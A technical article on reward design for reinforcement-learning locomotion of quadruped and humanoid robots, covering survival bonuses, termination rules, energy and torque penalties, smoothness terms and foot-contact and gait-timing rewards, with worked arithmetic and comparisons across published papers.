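A survival bonus doesn't directly favour standing over walking, since a robot collects it either way. The difference is the risk of a fall, which is much higher for a robot that is only learning to walk. Suppose walking earns the full tracking reward of 1 but carries a probability $p$ of falling at each step, while standing earns a partial tracking reward $s$ and is perfectly safe. Then

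$$V_{\mathrm{walk}} = \frac{b+1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}, \qquad V_{\mathrm{stand}} = \frac{b+s}{1-\gamma}$$

At a command of 0.5 m/s, the tracking kernel with σ = 0.25 gives a robot that stands still $s = 0.37$. With 50 steps a second, a discount factor of 0.99 and no survival bonus, walking is worth more than standing still once the robot can stay up for 1.2 seconds on average. With a bonus of 1, it must stay up for 4.3 seconds, and with a bonus of 5, for 17 seconds. A robot that has just started to step can't do that, so training may push it towards standing with its legs braced, which gives it no practice at walking. A large fall penalty has the same effect, because it is equivalent to a bonus.

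Published rewards differ widely in how much weight they give survival. In *A Hierarchical Framework for Humanoid Locomotion with Supernumerary Limbs*, Zhi (2025) trained a simulated H1 to copy recorded human walking while it carried two extra arms on its back. Following the principle "Survive First, Imitate Later", the reward gives 5.0 per step for survival and at most 0.22 for imitation, so a robot that stays up without imitating the walk earns 96% of the maximum. The reward also includes a fall penalty with a weight of 4, but this hardly matters because a fall also forfeits future survival bonuses, which total 500 at Zhi's discount factor of 0.99.

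By the formula above, if standing earned nothing for imitation, walking would earn more than standing only if the robot fell less than once in 2,250 steps. The robot still learned to walk. Once a policy almost never falls, walking and standing earn the same bonus, and even 0.22 is enough to favour walking. The weighting may still have affected the gait. Zhi found that the robot stepped with an irregular rhythm and that the forces under its two feet did not alternate perfectly, and suggests that training may have favoured stability over mimicry, though flaws in the recorded motion could also explain the imperfect alternation. The simulation did not limit the motors' torque, so a real H1 might not be able to walk this way.

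Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, use nearly the opposite balance, with 1.0 for survival and up to 4.5 for copying a reference motion. Survival alone earns 18% of the maximum. Their reward compares positions in the room as well as poses, so a robot that stands still loses reward when the reference walks away. Once the reference is half a metre ahead, the body-position term falls to about 6% of its maximum.

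### What counts as a fall

The rule that ends an episode also determines which gaits are possible. When Rudin and colleagues trained the quadruped ANYmal, trunk contact ended the episode, which ruled out sliding on the back or belly. Contact with the knees or shanks only incurred a penalty, which can be enough to prevent crawling if the weight is high. At the Lite3's collision weight of −1 per contact, crawling on two knees incurs a penalty of 2 per step, more than the whole task reward.

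*DeepMimic* (2018) trains simulated characters to copy recorded motion and ends the episode when the torso or head touches the ground. A character that falls therefore loses the remaining reward. According to the paper, without this rule the early training data would also consist mostly of a character struggling on the ground, and the network would use much of its capacity on those states. The drawback is that the policy gets no practice at standing up again.

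LeggedGym-Ex ends an episode if a listed body part touches something with a force above 10 N or if the trunk tilts too far. The default tilt limit is about 84 degrees, so a robot on its back triggers it but one flat on its belly doesn't. The default list of body parts is empty, so unless the designer fills it in, a robot can slide on its belly without ending the episode. The collision and height terms may still discourage this.

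Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, tried two rules for a simulated humanoid, one based on the distance from head to feet and the other on the distance from head to ground. The table compares the geometry of the two rules, assuming that the head-to-feet distance is measured in a straight line.

| The episode ends when | Used by | Ruled out | Still possible |
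|---|---|---|---|
| the trunk touches the ground | Rudin and colleagues | sliding on the back or belly | crawling on the knees, at a penalty |
| the torso or head touches the ground | *DeepMimic* | lying down, rolling over the back | crawling on hands and knees |
| the trunk tilts beyond about 84° | LeggedGym-Ex | lying on the back | sliding on the belly |
| head and feet are less than 0.9 m apart | Heess and colleagues | deep crouches, jumps with tucked legs | lying stretched out |
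| the head is less than 1.1 m above the ground | Heess and colleagues | lying, crawling, ducking low | jumps with tucked legs |

Ending the episode on any contact except at the feet would also exclude useful motions. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 90 cm humanoid that vaults over a box with one hand planted on it and braces with its arms to climb a platform too high for its legs. Some constraint methods also use termination to enforce other limits, such as torque limits.

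### Two early cases

In 2018, Irpan described a policy for HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional simulated runner with two legs, that had learned to move forward on its back. The standard task rewards forward speed, with a small penalty for effort. It has no reward term for being the right way up, and the episode continues when the runner turns over.

Irpan guessed that the policy got there in stages. During random movement, falling forward earned more than standing still. A stronger push turned the fall into a flip, which earned a little more. From there, sliding forward upside down was easier to learn than getting up and running. He called this a poor local optimum rather than reward hacking, a term he reserved for clever solutions that earn more than the intended one. The optimiser was at fault if running on its feet would have scored higher, but the missing terms also mattered because each stage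 increased the reward as written. Ending the episode at the flip would have prevented the policy from learning to slide upside down.

Heess and colleagues at DeepMind had deliberately kept their rewards simple a year earlier, to find out whether varied obstacle courses would produce good movement without detailed reward design. They trained a two-legged walker confined to a plane, a quadruped and a humanoid. The last two had the rewards

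$$r_{\mathrm{quadruped}} = v_x + 0.05\,n_z - 0.01\,\lVert u\rVert^2$$

$$r_{\mathrm{humanoid}} = \min(v_x, v_{\max}) - 0.005\,(v_x^2+v_y^2) - 0.05\,y^2 - 0.02\,\lVert u\rVert^2 + 0.02$$

Here $v_x$ is forward speed, $v_y$ sideways speed, $y$ the distance from the centre of the track and $u$ the motor commands. The uprightness measure $n_z$ is 1 when the trunk is upright and −1 when it is upside down. Turning over therefore lowers the quadruped's reward by 0.1, as much as slowing down by 0.1 m/s. The planar walker's weights on speed and uprightness are larger but in the same ratio. If either robot could run 0.1 m/s faster upside down, the extra speed would make up for the lost uprightness reward.

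The humanoid's reward has no uprightness term and relies on the head-distance rules instead. The survival bonus of 0.02 is tiny compared with the speed reward, which usually reached its cap at 4 m/s, so the bonus never made standing still worthwhile. The videos released with the paper became known for humanoids that ran with their arms swinging wildly. The reward has no term for the arms, so they affect it only through their motor commands and their effect on speed and balance. Swinging them may even have helped the humanoid stay up.

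Heess and colleagues call some of the humanoid's gaits "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory", and attribute them to gaps in the task specification, local optima or both. Training runs with different random seeds produced different gaits. Some of these gaits performed worse than others, which suggests that those runs were stuck in local optima. Others performed equally well, which suggests that the reward didn't distinguish between them. Heess and colleagues also obtained good-looking gaits on every terrain with these rewards.

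### Tilt, vertical speed and height

The usual remedy is to penalise tilt, vertical speed and deviation from a set height directly. On flat ground, these penalties mostly discourage bouncing and crouching. *Learning to Walk With Less* (Affonso, Tommaselli and colleagues, 2026), which trains quadrupeds only on flat terrain, treats excessive vertical velocity as a style fault. On stairs, a robot has to move upwards, so a penalty on vertical speed also penalises climbing.

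On stairs with steps 0.2 m high and 0.3 m deep, a robot moving forward at 0.5 m/s raises its trunk at 0.33 m/s on average. With the Lite3 weights, the vertical-speed penalty is then 0.22 per time step if the trunk stays level, while moving instead of standing still gains 0.63 in tracking reward, with σ = 0.25. At 1 m/s the penalty grows to 0.89 and the gain to 0.98, so climbing barely increases the total reward even before effort penalties are subtracted.

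A robot on stairs can avoid most of the penalty for vertical motion by pitching its trunk parallel to the stairs. LeggedGym-Ex measures vertical speed in the trunk's own frame, where a pitched robot moves straight ahead, so the robot receives only the tilt penalty of 0.06 per step. Raising the tilt weight to improve posture on flat ground also increases the penalty for pitching on stairs.

Robots can still learn to climb under these penalties. Rudin and colleagues penalised unwanted trunk velocities and used the same reward on every terrain. After 1,000 policy updates, their simulated robots had reached the hardest level, which had steps 20 cm high.

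A height penalty depends on the reference point for measuring height. If the reference is the floor where the robot started, the Lite3's height term reduces the reward by 1.0 per step once the robot has climbed one metre. If it is the ground under the trunk, climbing brings no penalty. Heess and colleagues measured the planar walker's torso height from its feet. A 10 cm crouch reduced the walker's reward as much as losing 0.01 m/s of speed, and the walker readily learned to duck under platforms.

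Recovery from a push also requires the robot to lean and dip. If it tilts by 20 degrees and drops by 10 cm for half a second, the Lite3 weights give a total penalty of about 0.8, whereas a fall could lose it 150 in future reward. The weights would have to be nearly two hundred times larger to make falling the better choice. Heavier penalties are more likely to do harm when the robot could stay up with either a stiff stance or a deep step, because they favour the stiff stance even if the deep step would leave it better prepared for the next push.

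A tight termination limit is riskier. If the episode ended at 30 degrees of tilt, the policy would never learn to recover from a 35-degree lean. LeggedGym-Ex allows recovery by setting a wide tilt limit and, by default, ending the episode only after the failure has lasted 0.1 seconds.

Designers relax these terms in several ways. The H1 settings that Modulabs reproduces turn off the vertical-speed penalty, probably because a humanoid's trunk rises and falls as it walks. *Template Model Inspired Task Space Learning for Robust Bipedal Locomotion* (2023) discourages large changes in the torso's orientation but does not restrict the pitch angle, so the robot can hold a lean. *Two-Stage Learning of Highly Dynamic Motions with Rigid and Articulated Soft Quadrupeds* (2023) penalises only the largest pitch angle during a jump, to make landing easier. After the robot reaches that angle, smaller tilts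 add no further penalty.

Other rewards change with the phase of the task or the terrain. *Learning Arm-Assisted Fall Damage Reduction and Recovery for Legged Mobile Manipulators* (2023) trains a quadruped with an arm to fall gently and stand up again. It rewards torso height only in the last two seconds of each episode, so the robot can first sink as low as needed to soften the impact. Chen and colleagues use a style reward from a network that compares the robot's motion with examples, and they switch from examples of walking to examples of the obstacle skill when the robot reaches a trigger position.

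## Energy, torque and smoothness penalties

A robot can track its command and stay upright while thrashing its legs. To discourage this, designers add regularisation terms, which penalise how the robot moves. The Lite3's reward, for example, has terms for torque, joint acceleration and action rate. Papers often say that such terms save energy, but they use "energy" for at least three different quantities.

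### What counts as energy

Mechanical power is the rate at which a motor does work on its joint:

$$P_j = \tau_j\,\dot q_j$$

Mechanical power is positive when the motor drives the motion and negative when the motor brakes it. A motor that holds a joint still has zero mechanical power regardless of its torque, so a power penalty is zero for a robot standing still in an awkward pose.

Squared torque, $\sum_j \tau_j^2$, is a proxy for motor heating, because a motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current and the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current. This term penalises holding a pose but ignores speed. A joint that holds 20 N·m without moving has a squared torque of 400 and a mechanical power of zero, while a joint that turns at 10 rad/s with 5 N·m has a squared torque of 25 and a mechanical power of 50 W. The battery supplies both the work and the heat, so neither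 squared torque nor mechanical power alone measures the total power it delivers.

On real robots, a gait can use less torque without using less power. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, the learned controller for ANYmal used about as much mechanical power as the most efficient earlier gait, a lateral walk, but at least 23% less torque. The paper attributes the lower torque to straighter knees.

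Cost of transport is the energy $E$ that a robot of mass $m$ uses to travel a distance $d$, divided by its weight and that distance:

$$C = \frac{E}{m g d}$$

A robot that uses energy without moving has an infinite cost of transport, so this measure doesn't favour standing still. However, a robot can lower its cost of transport by walking at its most energy-efficient speed instead of the commanded one.

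Cost of transport is also awkward to use at every time step because it is calculated over a distance. *Learning Human-like Locomotion Based on Biological Actuation and Rewards* (2024) uses two stages to train a simulated humanoid with muscles. The first stage rewards a low metabolic rate per unit of body weight at every time step. After training converges, the second stage rewards low energy use per unit of distance, calculated once at the end of each episode.

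Most locomotion rewards penalise power or torque at each time step, so they penalise energy use per second rather than per metre. The tracking kernel is flat at its peak, so a robot can usually reduce this penalty by walking slightly slower than commanded, while losing almost no tracking reward.

### How work can disappear from the reward

A penalty on mechanical power needs a rule for combining power across joints and handling negative values. *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) used the signed sum with a weight of 0.04. The robot was the A1, a quadruped of about 12 kg with twelve motors.

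With exact physics, the signed sum makes sense on level ground. A robot walking steadily has the same mechanical energy at the end of a stride as at the start, so the net work of its motors equals the energy lost to impacts, sliding and friction, which can't be negative.

Simulated contact is inexact, however. If the simulator pushes a foot out of the ground with more energy than the foot brought in, the motors can absorb the surplus. Motor power is then negative, and the penalty becomes a reward. At a weight of 0.04, absorbing 100 W would add 4 to the reward per step, more than half of the 7.5 for perfect tracking at Fu and colleagues' lowest speed. Their policies probably didn't rely on this, because the reported energy use was positive at every speed and the gaits worked on the real robot.

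Walking downhill has the same effect without any simulator error. A 12 kg robot loses 118 J of potential energy for every metre it descends, and the signed sum rewards its motors for absorbing that energy.

In *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision*, Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) trained an A1 robot to climb stairs with a depth camera. Three of the four had also worked on the 2021 paper, but this time the team penalised the absolute value of the work because, they explain, the policy could otherwise learn to earn positive reward by exploiting inaccuracies in contact simulation.

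Their printed formula, $|\tau \cdot \dot q|$, leaves another loophole because it sums power across the joints before taking the absolute value. If one joint drives at 50 W while another brakes at 50 W, the penalty is zero, whereas summing the absolute values would give 100 W. This kind of cancellation is common in walking. When a leg carries weight and the foot moves straight back under the trunk, the force is vertical and the motion horizontal, so the leg as a whole does no work, but the hip and knee can still do work of opposite sign.

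The formula may not match the training code, because the appendix gives the penalty both a minus sign and a negative weight, which taken literally would reward work. Either way, the choice matters little at the printed weight of 0.0001. A power of 100 W would subtract 0.01 per step, while perfect tracking at 0.35 m/s adds 2.45 and survival adds 1. *ECO* (2026) describes a general pattern in which energy penalties often do little to reduce excessive torque because designers avoid disrupting the main task.

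Summing absolute values closes both loopholes but also penalises useful braking. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) points out that a humanoid has to absorb energy to steady its torso. Its training method uses tilted gravity, as if the robot were on a downhill slope, and adds a penalty on positive work only. The table compares the four options.

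| Quantity penalised | One joint at +50 W, another at −50 W | One joint at −50 W |
|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0 W | −50 W, which earns reward |
| Absolute value of the sum | 0 W | 50 W |
| Sum of absolute values | 100 W | 50 W |
| Positive power only | 50 W | 0 W |

In steady walking on level ground, the last two options differ less than they appear to in the table. The motors can absorb only energy they supplied earlier, so a robot that does less positive work also has less energy to absorb. The difference matters more on slopes and after pushes.

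### Why standing still is attractive

A motionless robot has no mechanical power, no joint acceleration and no change of action. Its torque is also low if its legs are nearly straight. An untrained policy can therefore improve its reward quickly by moving less. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* describes how low penalties on torque and joint speed lead to unnatural motion, while high penalties lead to standing still.

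Fu and colleagues' reward shows where the balance lies. Without its small terms for sideways motion and turning, it is

$$r = 20\,v^* - 20\,\lvert v - v^*\rvert - 0.04\,P$$

where $v^*$ is the target speed, $v$ the actual speed and $P$ the total power. The first term is the survival bonus. A robot that stands still earns 0, and one that moves forward below the target speed earns $20v - 0.04P$. Moving is therefore better only if it takes less than 500 J per metre.

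The trained gaits stay well below this limit. But an early policy that draws 60 W while shuffling forward at 0.1 m/s uses 600 J per metre, and would earn more reward by standing still. In training, the robot learned to stand still at around iteration 500 of 15,000 and then began to move forward.

Many designers avoid this trap by phasing in the penalties. The ANYmal researchers multiplied every cost term except the velocity error by a factor $k$, which starts at 0.3 and grows after each training iteration:

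$$k_{j+1} = k_j^{\,0.997}$$

The factor reaches 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. The robot thus learns to follow the command first and to move economically later. The researchers recommend choosing the starting value by checking whether the robot tends to stand still during the first hundred iterations.

*Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains the quadruped Spot to walk while handling objects with an arm and sometimes a leg. Its regularisation terms start lower, at zero, and rise linearly to full weight over the first 10,000 training steps, which is meant to speed up convergence. However, nothing discourages a violent gait at the start, so the policy may have to unlearn one later. Neither paper isolates the effect of its schedule.

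Phasing in the penalties changes only the path of training, because once they reach full weight, the reward is the same as if they had been there from the start. If standing still earns more than walking under those final weights, further training can make the robot stand still again.

The task reward can also discourage standing still. The passive-dynamics paper adds a reward that is constant within a band of speeds and zero for a robot that stands still or moves backwards. Within the band, the robot can choose its own speed, rhythm and step length.

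The discount factor also affects posture. The ANYmal researchers used 0.9988, which halves the weight of a reward after 5.77 seconds. With a half-life of about two seconds, policies performed almost as well but stood less naturally. The researchers attribute this to the longer horizon penalising the torque used in standing more than the torque used in moving. Shifting into a better stance takes only brief effort, whereas a poor stance requires extra torque for as long as the robot holds it.

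### Gaits that emerge from saving energy

The best evidence for energy terms is Fu and colleagues' experiment. They trained one policy for each of three target speeds, with identical reward weights and no prescribed gait, and each policy learned a different gait. The table compares the policies' energy use in simulation with that of model predictive control (MPC), an engineered controller that repeatedly plans a short way ahead. They programmed the MPC controller with the matching gait at each speed. The energy figures are assumed to be in joules.

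| Target speed | Gait found | Learned policy | MPC | Saving | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | walk | 30.7 J/m | 87.0 J/m | 65% | 0.396 m/s |
| 0.9 m/s | trot | 41.2 J/m | 77.2 J/m | 47% | 0.914 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s | bounce | 90.7 J/m | 93.9 J/m | 3% | 1.714 m/s |

For a 12 kg robot, these figures give the learned gaits a mechanical cost of transport of about 0.26, 0.35 and 0.77. The feet landed one after another in the walk and in diagonal pairs in the trot. In the bounce, all four feet landed at about the same time, and the robot spent roughly half of each cycle in the air. The real A1 showed the same footfall patterns.

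Without the energy term, every policy tapped its feet at high frequency, which would not have transferred to the real robot and could have burnt out its motors. With the term, torque, foot slip, joint speed and other quantities that designers usually penalise separately fell during training.

The energy savings are weaker evidence because Fu and colleagues trained their policies to minimise this energy, while the MPC controller does not optimise energy directly and follows a preset path for each swinging leg. The saving also almost disappears at 1.5 m/s.

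They also compare the robot with animals using the Froude number, $v^2/(gh)$, where $v$ is speed and $h$ is hip height. The robot's values of 0.06, 0.32 and 1.11 are close to those at which sheep change gait. But the Froude number depends only on speed and hip height, so this match comes largely from the choice of target speeds.

Other parts of the set-up ruled out crawling and the most extreme flailing, regardless of energy use. An episode ended if the robot's height fell below 0.28 m, or if its trunk pitched by more than 11 degrees or rolled by more than 23 degrees. The policy could move each joint target by at most 0.4 rad from the standing pose.

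Uneven ground was also essential, since all ten runs trained on flat ground with the same energy term produced tilted, unstable gaits. A single policy trained across all speeds learned only two of the three gaits, walking and trotting, although trotting is inefficient at high speed. It learned all three when it was trained at first to copy the three specialist policies.

The ANYmal policies were also trained with effort penalties and no prescribed gait. The policy that followed velocity commands learned to trot, while the one trained for high speed learned a gait with long, asymmetric flight phases, which is uncommon in nature. The researchers suspect that this gait is one of several nearly optimal solutions. If so, low effort alone doesn't determine the gait.

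Energy terms can also fail to penalize damaging behavior. Agarwal and colleagues tested a policy without vision that got down the stairs in every trial, but it fell onto each step and then caught itself. The impacts detached the robot's right hind hip. On level ground, an energy penalty indirectly discourages hard landings because the motors have to replace the energy lost in each impact. On the way down stairs, gravity replaces that energy without extra work from the motors.

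The evidence on humanoids is more mixed. In the experiment with the muscle-driven humanoid, the posture at the start of each episode strongly affected whether the robot learned to walk like a human, so the energy reward alone was not enough. *ECO* argues that the weight of an energy penalty is hard to tune because it has no clear physical meaning, and treats energy as a constraint instead.

Some terms intended to save energy don't measure it. *Learning Bipedal Walking On Planned Footsteps For Humanoid Robots* includes a torque term partly to improve energy efficiency:

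$$r_{\mathrm{torque}} = \exp\Big(-0.25\sum_j \lvert\tau_j - \tau_{j,\mathrm{prev}}\rvert/12\Big)$$

The term depends only on how much the torque changes between steps, so a robot that keeps a high, steady torque on its knees receives full reward. Because of the exponential, the term is already below 0.01 when torque changes by an average of 20 N·m per joint per step, so even rougher motion barely lowers the reward further. The robots in this paper weigh 62 kg and over 100 kg, so changes of this size are plausible when a foot lands.

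### Vibration and on-off control

A policy can hold a joint near a desired angle by switching its command rapidly between two extremes. The leg's inertia averages out the switching, so the trunk hardly moves and the tracking reward stays high. On a real robot, the same commands heat the motors, wear out the gears and shake the sensors. The action-rate term penalizes the switching, and the joint-acceleration term penalizes the resulting vibration.

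The Lite3 weights illustrate how well an action-rate penalty separates smooth motion from rapid switching. Suppose the policy acts 50 times a second and all twelve joint targets swing smoothly by 0.3 rad either side of their default twice a second. The average penalty is 0.0003 per step. If the targets instead jump between the same extremes at every step, the penalty is 0.043, more than a hundred times as large. But this is only 3% of the maximum task reward, so switching would still increase the total reward if it raised the tracking reward by more than the penalty.

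A higher weight discourages switching more strongly, but it can make the robot sluggish. If a joint target moves by $D$ in $n$ equal steps, the total penalty is

$$w\,n\left(\frac{D}{n}\right)^2 = \frac{w\,D^2}{n}$$

Making the same movement in twice the time halves the penalty. At the Lite3's weight of 0.01, twelve joints that each move 0.6 rad in 0.1 s to catch a fall incur a total penalty of 0.009, which is negligible. At a weight of 1, the penalty would be 0.86, which would encourage slower reactions to small disturbances.

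The best weight also depends on the control rate. The same smooth movement is divided into four times as many steps at 200 Hz as at 50 Hz, so its total penalty falls to a quarter. Commands that switch at every step receive the same penalty per step at both rates, so their penalty per second is four times as large at 200 Hz.

The acceleration and action-rate penalties only partly overlap. Contact forces or a badly damped joint can make a leg vibrate under constant commands, and only the acceleration term measures this vibration. Rapid switching in the commands that the motors and gears filter out shows up mainly in the action rate.

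In *T-GMP*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) use joint torque and acceleration to evaluate a full-size humanoid on several kinds of terrain. They report an average joint acceleration of 502 rad/s² with a standard deviation of 595. Such a large spread suggests short bursts of acceleration, which are expected when feet hit the ground. If both figures describe the same samples, the mean squared acceleration is 2.4 times that of a constant acceleration with the same average. A squared penalty therefore falls heavily on the bursts, even when ordinary footsteps cause them. Guo and colleagues take smaller fluctuations as a sign of smoother and more natural motion, but a stiff shuffle could also have small fluctuations.

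Smoothness penalties can't make up for a poor motor model. "Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots" penalised abrupt changes in the policy's output and trained a policy for the ANYmal robot using a neural network that predicted each motor's real response. It repeated the training with two simpler motor models, one that assumed ideal motors and one based on engineering equations. Both policies made the real robot shake its limbs violently and fall before completing a step, probably because the models did not capture the delays properly.

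### Smoothness built into the policy

Designers can also build smoothness into the training of the network and leave the reward alone. Conditioning for action policy smoothness (CAPS) adds two penalties to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

$$L_T = \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1})\rVert, \qquad L_S = \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(\tilde s_t)\rVert$$

$\pi(s_t)$ is the policy's output for the input $s_t$, and $\tilde s_t$ is a slightly altered copy of that input. $L_T$ penalizes sudden changes in output from one step to the next, and $L_S$ penalizes different outputs for nearly identical inputs.

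A Lipschitz-constrained policy limits how steeply its output can change as its input changes. In practice, training usually penalises steep slopes without forbidding them.

A smoothness penalty in the loss gives a more direct training signal than one in the reward. An action-rate penalty enters the reward as a single number, and the algorithm has to learn by trial and error which commands caused it. A penalty in the loss can be differentiated to find how each network weight should change. It still favours standing still, because a network that always outputs the same pose incurs no penalty under either method.

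These methods can also make a robot sluggish. Suppose a push changes the trunk's speed by 0.5 m/s, and the robot has to move a joint target by 0.3 rad to stay up. If the policy responds only to the measured speed, its output must change by at least 0.6 rad for each 1 m/s. A measurement error of 0.08 m/s, the largest that the ANYmal researchers added in training, then shifts the target by about 0.05 rad. A policy less sensitive to speed would jitter less but respond too weakly to the push. Comparisons of smoothness methods therefore need to include push recovery and tracking accuracy, since a robot can always move more smoothly by responding less.

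## Foot contact and gait timing terms

Because tracking terms measure the trunk and effort terms measure the joints, a robot that shuffles with its feet sliding along the floor can earn nearly full reward. Rudin and colleagues found that their ANYmal always learned to trot, but often dragged a leg or held its trunk too high or too low until they retuned the reward weights. *Tutorial 6*, a guide on the forum of the robot maker Menlo, recommends training with velocity tracking and uprightness first, watching the robot, and then adding terms for air time and other aspects of foot contact to correct what went wrong.

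### Time in the air

Rudin and colleagues' reward contains the same air-time term as the Lite3's. Whenever a foot touches down, the term adds

$$r_{\mathrm{air}} = t^{\mathrm{air}} - 0.5$$

where $t^{\mathrm{air}}$ is the number of seconds the foot has just spent in the air. They added it to encourage longer steps, which they found more visually appealing.

The term discourages steps with swings shorter than 0.5 s. For example, a foot that swings for 0.3 s incurs a penalty of 0.2 at touchdown, while a foot that stays on the ground incurs none. A 0.5 s swing is long for a small robot. In a trot where one diagonal pair of legs always carries the weight, it goes with a 0.5 s stance. At 1 m/s, the trunk then travels 0.5 m over each planted foot, which is more than the Lite3's target trunk height of 0.36 m.

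In the online discussion *How to tune feet_air_time weight for reward*, a user describes training a Go2 quadruped. Without this term, the robot barely lifted its feet and learned something like a pronk, in which all four feet leave the ground together. With it, the robot never learned to step. This result is expected from the arithmetic, and raising the weight, which the user also tried, makes short steps even less rewarding. But lowering the threshold didn't help either, so something else may have been wrong.

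Once a swing lasts more than half a second, holding the leg up for longer earns more reward. A foot that swings for 0.8 s and stands for 0.2 s earns 0.30 per second, while one that swings for 2.0 s and stands for 0.1 s earns 0.71 per second (1.5 every 2.1 s). A foot that never comes down earns nothing, so the term favours holding a leg up and briefly touching the ground occasionally. Discounting limits how long the swing should last. With a discount factor of 0.99, 50 control steps per second and a stance of 0.1 s, the best swing lasts about 1.7 s.

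How much this matters depends on the term's weight. As with a fall penalty, even a large weight can have a small effect, because the term applies only at touchdown. Rudin and colleagues gave air time twice the weight of linear-velocity tracking, but four feet with 0.8 s swings produce a reward of only 2.4 per second, compared with 50 for perfect tracking. Holding up one leg this way would add only about 0.8 per second, so the robot would benefit only if it could walk almost as well on three legs.

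For the two-legged H1, the code that Modulabs reproduces uses a different formula. At every step in which exactly one foot is on the ground, the robot earns

$$r_{\mathrm{air}} = \min(t^{\mathrm{stance}},\; t^{\mathrm{swing}},\; 0.4)$$

where $t^{\mathrm{stance}}$ is how long the standing foot has been down and $t^{\mathrm{swing}}$ is how long the other foot has been up. With both feet down or both in the air, it earns nothing. The table applies both formulas to a biped that always has one foot on the ground when it steps. The columns use different units, so only the pattern within each column is comparable.

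| Motion | Touchdown term, both feet, per second | Capped term, average per step |
|---|---|---|
| Both feet stay down | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating steps of 0.3 s | −0.67 | 0.15 |
| Alternating steps of 0.8 s | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Alternating steps of 2.0 s | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| One foot stays up | 0 | 0.40 |

The capped term rewards a short step more than a shuffle, so an early policy gets some reward for briefly lifting a foot. The cap also reduces the gain from very long swings, but standing on one leg indefinitely now earns the most reward.

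Other terms in the H1's reward discourage balancing on one foot to collect the capped term. The capped term has a weight of 0.25 and adds at most 0.1 per step, while standing still under a command of 0.5 m/s loses 0.63 in tracking reward. Gliding on one foot at that speed would keep the tracking reward, but a penalty on sliding feet would subtract 0.125. Hopping on one leg earns little from the capped term because the stance timer restarts at every landing.

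Rudin and colleagues also found that the touchdown term was not enough for a biped. Cassie learned a walking gait only after they added a reward for standing on one foot.

### Slip and clearance

A slip term penalises the speed of any foot that is touching the ground. Its strength varies widely between reward functions. Dragging one foot at 0.8 m/s incurs a penalty equal to 10% of the maximum tracking reward for the H1 and 2.7% for the Lite3. The penalty is less than 0.1% for the ANYmal controller in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), whose reward squares the foot's speed and multiplies the result by 0.003.

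The H1 code counts a foot as touching the ground when the contact force exceeds 1 N. It therefore doesn't penalize a foot that skims a millimetre above the floor, although on a real floor that foot would catch on a cable. The code also measures speed at the ankle, which moves when a foot rolls from heel to toe, so a strong slip penalty may encourage flat-footed steps even when the foot isn't sliding.

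Designers use clearance terms to control how high a foot swings. A reward that grows with height would favour marching with the knees up. The reward for the 2022 ANYmal controller instead penalises a swinging foot that is more than 0.2 m above the highest terrain measured around it, to prevent unnecessarily high steps. It doesn't need to encourage lifting because the policy adjusts a built-in stepping motion that already raises each foot by 0.2 m.

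The choice of reference height matters when a robot trips. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), an earlier ANYmal controller lifted its left front foot by at most 12.9 cm on flat ground. When the foot caught on a 16.8 cm step, the robot raised it by up to 22.5 cm and got over. A term that rewards closeness to one fixed height would discourage this reflex, and so would a 20 cm ceiling measured from the floor. The same ceiling measured from the top of the step would leave plenty of room for it.

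Some designers penalise bad contacts directly. Menlo's *Reward Design*, which documents the training of the humanoid Asimov, includes a stumble penalty for when the horizontal force on a foot is large compared with the vertical force. On level ground, friction limits this ratio, so a high value usually means the foot has hit something upright, such as the front of a stair. Another penalty applies to contact forces above about 350 N, to discourage stomping and protect the robot. Menlo also rewards air time to discourage shuffling.

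### Rewarding a gait by the clock

Designers can also specify when each foot should be on the ground. Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*, did this for Cassie. A clock $\phi$ runs from 0 to 1 in every stride. Each foot should swing for a fixed share of the stride and stand for the rest. The reward for one foot is

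$$R_{\mathrm{foot}} = -P_{\mathrm{swing}}(\phi)\,\big(1 - e^{-\lVert f\rVert^2/100}\big) - P_{\mathrm{stance}}(\phi)\,\big(1 - e^{-2\lVert v\rVert^2}\big)$$

where $f$ is the force on the foot and $v$ its velocity. During its swing a foot may move freely but must not press on the ground, and during its stance it may press but must not move. $P_{\mathrm{swing}}$ and $P_{\mathrm{stance}}$ are the probabilities that the clock is in each phase. They are close to 0 or 1 for most of the stride and change gradually in between, which Siekmann and colleagues found made learning more stable.

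This formula penalises a dragged foot in both phases. If the phases are equally long, a foot sliding at 0.5 m/s under a load of 20 N or more loses about 0.7 per step on average, while a proper step loses almost nothing.

The gait terms also penalize standing still. In a walk, one foot should be swinging at any moment, so a motionless robot gets a penalty close to 1 at every time step. Siekmann and colleagues gave the gait terms a weight of 0.4 in the reward for their multi-gait policy. A robot that stands still when commanded to move at 0.5 m/s therefore loses 0.4 in gait reward and only 0.19 in velocity reward. Stepping in place avoids the larger loss. The formula doesn't include foot height, so the robot can still skim its feet just above the floor without penalty.

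The offset between the two feet's schedules determines the gait. With an offset of half a stride, the robot walks, or runs if each swing lasts longer than half the stride. With no offset it hops, and with offsets in between it gallops. Skipping needs four phases per stride instead of two. Siekmann and colleagues trained policies for these gaits and transferred them to the physical Cassie robot. They also trained one policy that could stand, hop, gallop, walk and run, and change smoothly between them.

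The designer fixes the duration of the stride, the share spent in swing and the offset between the feet. The policy chooses where the feet land and how the joints move. It also needs the clock as an input, because the reward for a given posture depends on the clock, which the policy could not otherwise observe. Training also included smoothness penalties and a separate loss that encouraged left-right symmetry, so the timing terms were not solely responsible for the results.

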